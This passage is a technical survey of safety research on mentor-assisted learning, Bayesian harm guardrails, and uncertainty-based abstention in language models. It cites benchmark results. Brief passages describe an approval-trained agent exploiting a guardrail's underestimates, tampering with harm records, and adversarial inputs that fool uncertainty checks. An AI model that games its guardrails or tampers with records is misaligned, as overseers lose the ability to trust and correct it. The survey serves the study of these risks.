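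Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. A risky action has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 under them, and a familiar action has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. With $b=95\%$, the agent considers the first two models. Across these two, the lowest expected reward is 0.2 for the risky action and 0.4 for the familiar one, so the agent chooses the familiar one.

To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its pessimistic estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

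The theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both on the agent's lists, which may be infinite but must be countable, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The theorems do not bound how quickly this happens.

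The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, consider a copy of the true world-model in which reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy fits the data as well as the truth, so no evidence can rule it out. While the copy is among the models the agent considers, any policy that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers. If the copy's initial probability is $w_E$, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

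$$\frac{1-b}{w_E}.$$

The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. But the agent's list must include the altered copy, which limits how complex the event can be. The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w_E$ is 0.00001, keeping the chance below 1% requires $b=99.99999\%$. The theorem applies equally to beneficial events, which the agent will also leave to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that the calculations are intractable in general.

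### How often an agent must ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the list of world-models with a measure of similarity. At each step, the agent receives an input, then acts or asks the mentor. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. If $\mu_t$ gives this chance at step $t$, the agent's regret over $T$ steps is

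$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{agent's action}),$$

the difference between their chances of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

Their negative result is that an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor may be perfectly safe. For example, if the inputs fall into 10,000 regions, each with its own correct action, an agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 regions. It makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake has on average a 0.0025% chance of causing catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 0.001%.

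A guarantee is possible under two assumptions. The first is local generalisation, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar input is nearly as safe as taking the mentor's action for the current one, with any loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between the inputs. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class is learnable in this sense if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. It is also learnable if it has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter limit on the class's flexibility, even when an adversary chooses each input.

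The algorithm follows the policies that have best matched the mentor so far and asks at random on a small share of steps. It also asks whenever its proposed action has no precedent from the mentor on a sufficiently similar input. Random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each. If $n$ numbers describe each input, then apart from constants and logarithms,

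$$\text{regret}\approx T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad \text{queries}\approx T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} .$$

Both the regret and the share of steps with a query fall to zero, but the share can fall very slowly:

| Numbers describing an input | Queries in a million steps | Increase in steps needed to halve the query rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 2 | 250,000 | 1,024 times |
| 10 | 720,000 | 4.4 trillion times |

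These are upper bounds for this algorithm, so an agent may need to ask fewer questions in practice. Still, the table suggests that the theorem guarantees little reduction in the mentor's workload when the agent's inputs are complex. Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so low regret is little evidence of safety if the mentor is unsafe.

In that setting, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward when actions have permanent effects and nobody can reset the environment. In the paper's example, an agent without help cannot tell which of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and which leads to low reward forever. With a mentor and local generalisation, the algorithm's rate of asking for help and its average loss of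 reward per step, relative to the mentor, both approach zero. The loss may again fall very slowly when the inputs have many dimensions.

An agent that avoids Bayesian inference does not need to list the true world among the possibilities in advance, but it still has to recognise when two situations call for the same action. The tests on satellite images showed that a network's features may barely change when an image loses information the task needs. An agent that judged similarity by such features might not ask for help when it should.

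### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which member is right, the committee's highest estimate of harm is a safe upper bound. The guardrail makes this bound less conservative by excluding theories that the data have made implausible.

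It sorts the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the running total down to that point. In this example, four theories assess one action:

| Posterior probability | Share of running total | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1% |
| 30% | 37.5% | 2% |
| 15% | 15.8% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by posterior probability, is 8.6%, so a guardrail that used the average with a limit of 10% would allow the action. With $\alpha=0.1$, the cautious guardrail keeps the first three theories and uses the highest prediction, 20%, so it blocks the action. With $\alpha=0.04$, it keeps all four, so the bound rises to 90%.

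The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability $p^*$. If $\alpha<\delta p^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound for any action. The guarantee holds even if the observations depend on one another, as an agent's do. The proof uses the fact that evidence generated by the true theory rarely counts heavily against it, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the theory's posterior probability never falls below $\delta p^*$.

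With many theories, the condition makes the guardrail very cautious. For 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta=5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, so even very improbable theories can block an action. If the observations are independent and identically distributed, a simpler rule can use the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, but its guarantee holds only after an unknown number of observations.

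Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten actions and up to 25 steps, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show a practical advantage over averaging.

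Even an agent that estimates the probability of harm perfectly needs a strict limit on the risk of each action, because risk accumulates. If every permitted action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, only 7% of 25-step games end without one.

The researchers list several objections to their own proposal. Some theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions, and the researchers have no upper bound on how much this would hamper an agent. Computing the posterior and finding the most cautious plausible theory are both hard, and someone has to define harm in a form the system can learn.

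Another difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make identical predictions until the recording fails. If the guardrail keeps both theories, and tampering with the records counts as harm under "harm occurred", it can block the first attempt to tamper. But once the recording fails, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory, "harm was recorded".

A neural network would probably have to approximate the posterior, and the guarantee does not cover the network's errors. An agent trained to get its actions approved could learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates, just as language models learn to exploit errors in a reward model.

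## Language models: confidence, abstention and manipulated inputs

A classifier for medical scans gives a probability to each diagnosis on a fixed list. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its probabilities are only for the next token. It has too many possible answers to list, and many differently worded answers mean the same thing.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives a probability of 40% to "Canberra", 30% to "It is Canberra" and 30% to "The capital is Canberra". The most probable string has a probability of only 40%, although all three name the same city.

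### Measuring confidence in text

The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of the generated tokens, but this penalises long answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each give a score of 35%. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore used the geometric mean, which is 90% here. They could compute it for only one of the three models they tested, because users can't access token probabilities for the other two.

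Stated confidence works with any model, since the user just asks for a number. But the number is more generated text, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, cite earlier work that found it often overconfident. They used a related score, which shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. If $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$ are the logits of the two possible replies, the confidence is

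$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}}-\ell_{\text{False}})}}.$$

A third approach samples several answers to the same question and measures how many agree. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers first have to be grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts two answers in the same group if a second network judges that each implies the other. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes, semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the samples.

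Ten sampled answers to the question about Australia might look like this:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (three times), "It is Canberra" (twice), "The capital is Canberra" | 60% |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (twice), "Sydney is the capital" | 30% |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 10% |

The entropy is 2.4 bits if every wording counts as a separate answer, but grouping answers by meaning lowers it to 1.3 bits, the semantic entropy. If all ten answers had named Canberra, the semantic entropy would have been zero, even if every answer were worded differently.

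The grouping takes a lot of computation, because ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair needs two checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, and develops an estimate that takes less computation. A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time. It samples 25 responses, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over these three groups.

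Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary, which is only indirectly related to whether they are true. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is zero and the error passes any threshold. Ensembles of classifiers have the same weakness when their members share a mistake. An ambiguous question can also produce varied answers even if the model has learned all the relevant facts, so the score doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

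### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers reward models for guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer is right with probability $p$, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores zero, so a model maximises its expected score by always guessing.

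A penalty for errors changes this. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule with a threshold $\tau$, under which a right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and abstaining earns zero. The expected score for answering is

$$p(1-\tau)-(1-p)\tau=p-\tau,$$

so answering pays only if $p>\tau$. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of $1-\tau$. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the other 40, and the second guesses and gets four of them right:

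| Scoring rule | Abstains when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One point per right answer | 60 | 64 |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 30 | 14 |
| $\tau=0.85$ | 9 | −21 |

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention. They think adding more specialised tests for hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, won't be enough while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. A better scoring rule only supplies an incentive, and the model still needs a good estimate of $p$ to act on it.

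Errors also have an earlier cause. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit the model to a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this can produce errors even if the text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Let $e$ be this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones. The share of the model's own statements that are false is then at least

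$$2e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where $V$ and $E$ are the sets of valid and false statements. The term $\delta$ is a form of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model and the real text give to the statements labelled valid. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is small. With $e=10\%$ and $\delta=2\%$, at least 17.7% of the model's statements are false.

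Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would fit its training text poorly.

### How well models abstain

For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. For example, one asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. They also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting the information before the final question.

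Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on a set of medical cases. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average in two models. These models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Allowing longer reasoning improved accuracy but generally made abstention even worse. An instruction that encouraged abstention helped. The small language model used to identify abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

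*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to abstain. The failure may therefore come partly from how training turns that information into an answer.

The models in AbstentionBench date from the generation of GPT-4o and o1. Zong and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5 mini, on factual questions that all have answers. Whenever a model abstained, they asked again and required a best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. Their own method, I-CALM, asks for a confidence, announces rewards for answering and abstaining, and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts:

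| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 97% | 53.3% | 5% | 99% |
| Instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 47% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 64% | 81% |

The plain instruction prevented most wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. With the same instruction, an older Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions. On GPT-5 mini, I-CALM ranked answers slightly worse than a simple threshold on stated confidence but was better calibrated (expected calibration error of 0.10 versus 0.17). I-CALM did better than the threshold on the other two models.

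GPT-5 mini also didn't follow the announced rewards very closely. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 70%. Only 64.5% of the model's answers were right, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses a second model to decide which answers to trust. The first model gives an answer with three to five supporting claims. The second accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. The first may then defend or change its answer. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it.

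They tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked by Claude Haiku 4.5, the system answered 77% of questions and got 84.2% of those right. With GPT-5.4 checked by a smaller version of itself, it answered 43% and got 97.6% of those right, compared with 62.8% on the rest. Because the test set is small, the second result is only about two errors in 85 answers, and a 95% upper bound on the true error rate would be about 7%.

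The method also depends on a competent checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, some weaker pairs accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

### An answering threshold with a guarantee

A developer who wants at most 10% of a model's answers to be wrong can't determine the right abstention threshold from the uncertainty scores alone. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set it with much the same confidence bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for image classifiers. They check $K$ thresholds fixed in advance, rather than running a binary search, and allow each bound a failure probability of $\delta/K$. Of the thresholds whose bounds are within the limit, they use the one that accepts the most answers. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the limit is unattainable.

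If future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the method returns either no threshold or one that satisfies the limit.

Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration answers, 80 of them wrong, and $\delta=5\%$. If the developer considers only this threshold, the exact bound is 9.6%, which is within a 10% limit. If the threshold is one of 20 candidates, the bound rises to 10.7%, which exceeds the limit.

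Dong and Shinnou tested seven fairly small models, using semantic entropy from ten samples. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, and used one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. These are some of the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Answered with a 5% limit | Splits with no threshold at 5% | Answered with a 10% limit |
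|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 of 100 | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 of 100 | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | none | 99.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 of 100 | 56.7% |

Average error among the accepted answers usually stayed below the limit. One exception was Vicuna-13B on a set of common-sense questions with a 5% limit. The method found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error in those was 5.5%. This can be compatible with the guarantee, which counts a split with no threshold as a success. A developer who does get a threshold in such a marginal case should be less than 95% confident that it keeps error below the limit.

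The experiments also depart from the theorem. Dong and Shinnou treat every calibration score as a candidate threshold and allow each a failure probability of $\delta$ instead of $\delta/K$. They justify this with a test that checks thresholds in a fixed order, but such a test has to stop at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues past it. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover the reported results. On TriviaQA, they also count an answer as right if it is similar enough to the reference, so the guarantee limits dissimilar answers, which may not be the same as false ones.

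### Training models to abstain

Developers can instead train the model itself to answer "I don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether such training improves the choice of which answers to withhold. If the original model is wrong on a share $r_0$ of questions, the selective risk at coverage $c$ is

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

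Here $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the system withholds answers to 30 of them, 25 of which would have been wrong. It then makes 15 errors in 70 answers, an error rate of 21.4%. If training also corrects four of those 15 errors, the error rate falls to 15.7%, even though the system is no better at choosing what to withhold.

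Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in TruthRL, which trains a model with the highest reward for right answers, the lowest for wrong ones, and one in between for abstaining. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions it declined to answer were ones the original model got wrong. A threshold on the original model's semantic entropy did about as well, at 84.6%, and TruthRL's advantage came from better answers.

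They therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a confidence threshold afterwards. One of their confidence scores came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives average error rates, with each row comparing the methods at the coverage of the abstention-trained model:

| Abstention training method | With abstention training | Original model, semantic entropy threshold | Accuracy training, probe threshold |
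|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A threshold also lets the developer choose the coverage. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. The result parallels, for language models, the finding that SelectiveNet's advantage came from a better classifier. But all three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on two of them TruthRL slightly outperformed the probe method on average.

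Terven and colleagues also had more success with a separate selector. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers to TriviaQA questions. Compared with a calibrated threshold on the original model's own judgement, this raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the model itself to abstain gave no consistent gain, though the training runs were short. When they applied the selector to another question set, NQ-Open, without recalibrating it, it scored worse under the rule $p-\tau$ than a system that always abstains.

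A model can also decide, before trying a problem, whether to hand it to a stronger system. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to attempt problems they can't solve, and that instructions alone didn't fix this. Training on only the labels "solve" or "delegate" often destroyed the ability the model was supposed to assess. Models trained this way kept, on average, 34% of their performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning that rewarded models for correctly predicting whether they would succeed kept about 100% in both, and usually gave the best predictions too.

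### Missing knowledge and harmful requests

A model may decline because it is likely to be wrong, because the question has no answer, or because the request is harmful. Zong and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues both separate harmful requests from their main subject. A benchmark that didn't distinguish between these reasons could reward a model for refusing more requests even if it still guessed at obscure facts.

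Uncertainty scores have proved useful for finding likely errors, but they have no obvious connection with harm. If a model has learned the answer to a dangerous question thoroughly, ten sampled answers would agree and semantic entropy would be zero. It would also be zero if all ten samples were refusals. If five were refusals and five gave the same answer, the entropy would be 1 bit. A score like that could in principle flag requests that the model doesn't refuse reliably, but these experiments don't test this, and a threshold on the score couldn't separate such requests from obscure factual questions.

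A developer therefore needs a separate estimate of whether a request is harmful, with its own threshold. The fallback should also differ, because a system that lacks an answer can search for more information or pass the question to a specialist, but doing either with a harmful request might help the person who made it.

### Paraphrase, misleading context and manipulation

Sampling a model repeatedly shows how much its answers vary for one wording of a question. A model might answer "Canberra" ten times to one wording and "Sydney" ten times to a paraphrase. Semantic entropy would be zero for each wording, although one of the answers must be wrong. Pooling the 20 answers would give an entropy of 1 bit and reveal the inconsistency.

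Misleading context is harder to detect this way. If a chatbot finds a web page that names Sydney as Australia's capital and relies on it, every sample and every paraphrase may repeat the error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* describes semantic entropy as depending only on the model's own output distribution, so text that moves the whole distribution to the same wrong answer leaves no disagreement to measure. The false-premise questions in AbstentionBench are a mild version of this problem, and models often gave definite answers as if the premise were true.

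An attacker who can write part of the input can search for text that has this effect. As with images, the altered input must produce both a wrong answer and a low uncertainty score. The threat model is harder to define for text. A change of 8/255 per pixel leaves an image looking the same, while adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Designers usually allow changes that preserve the meaning, but a person or a model has to judge which ones do. A second model that checks the answer can also make mistakes. Sedoc and colleagues warn that the first model may defend a wrong answer persuasively, and they tested their method on exam questions, where nobody was trying to deceive the checker.

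Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose that a model's uncertainty should be high wherever small changes to the input alter its prediction. Their score is

$$\mathrm{SUA}(x)=S(x)-\lambda H(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the average change in the output distribution over paraphrases and small edits, $H(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In one example, a minor edit to a question about the capital of France gives a sensitivity of 0.34, while the entropy is only 0.02. With $\lambda=1$, the score is 0.32, a sign of unjustified confidence. Their training method penalises positive scores and lowers this one to −0.03.

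On question answering, they report that training improved accuracy on altered inputs from 61.8% to 73.1% and reduced the expected calibration error from 0.142 to 0.058. Ordinary adversarial training also improved accuracy on altered inputs, to 69.8%, but it raised the calibration error to 0.157 and worsened calibration on their other two tasks as well.

These figures are weak evidence. The account of the experiments doesn't include the names of the models or datasets. The test edits are sampled from the same kinds used in training, so the results don't measure robust accuracy under an adaptive attack. The main theorem also has a gap. It first bounds the worst-case error using the largest change in the output, then replaces this with the average change. If 99 edits have no effect and one changes the output by 1, the average is 0.01 and the largest is 1, so the average can't serve as an upper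 bound.

The proposed abstention rule can also let a system answer when it is very uncertain, because the system abstains when the score is high, and high entropy lowers the score. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers however the question is worded, $S$ is zero and the score is strongly negative, so the system answers. Comparing sensitivity with uncertainty may still help find misplaced confidence, but a system would need a separate limit on entropy to avoid guessing.

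### Calibration, robustness and general capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. It combined each model's results on capability benchmarks into one score and compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was high for truthfulness and "static" adversarial robustness, and relatively low for calibration and "dynamic" adversarial robustness. The two kinds of robustness probably differ because a static test uses a fixed set of inputs, which better models learn to handle, while a dynamic test finds new attacks against each model.

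Newer work gives little reason to expect abstention to improve automatically. AbstentionBench found almost no effect of model size, and *Reliability Scales Inversely* argues that hallucinations build up faster in bigger models. Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and found that before training they were about equally poor at predicting which mathematics problems they could solve. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy sometimes made a model's own confidence scores considerably worse at ranking its errors, especially in Llama. Refitting a probe after training mostly avoided this loss. However, Kirichenko and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models, with the right prompt, give better calibrated estimates of whether they are correct.

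Greater accuracy still makes a risk limit easier to meet. In Dong and Shinnou's tests on TriviaQA, the share of questions that Qwen2.5 models could answer within a 5% risk limit rose from 24% to 62% as model size increased from 3 to 14 billion parameters. But this advantage applies to questions like those in the calibration set, and an attacker can choose questions unlike these.
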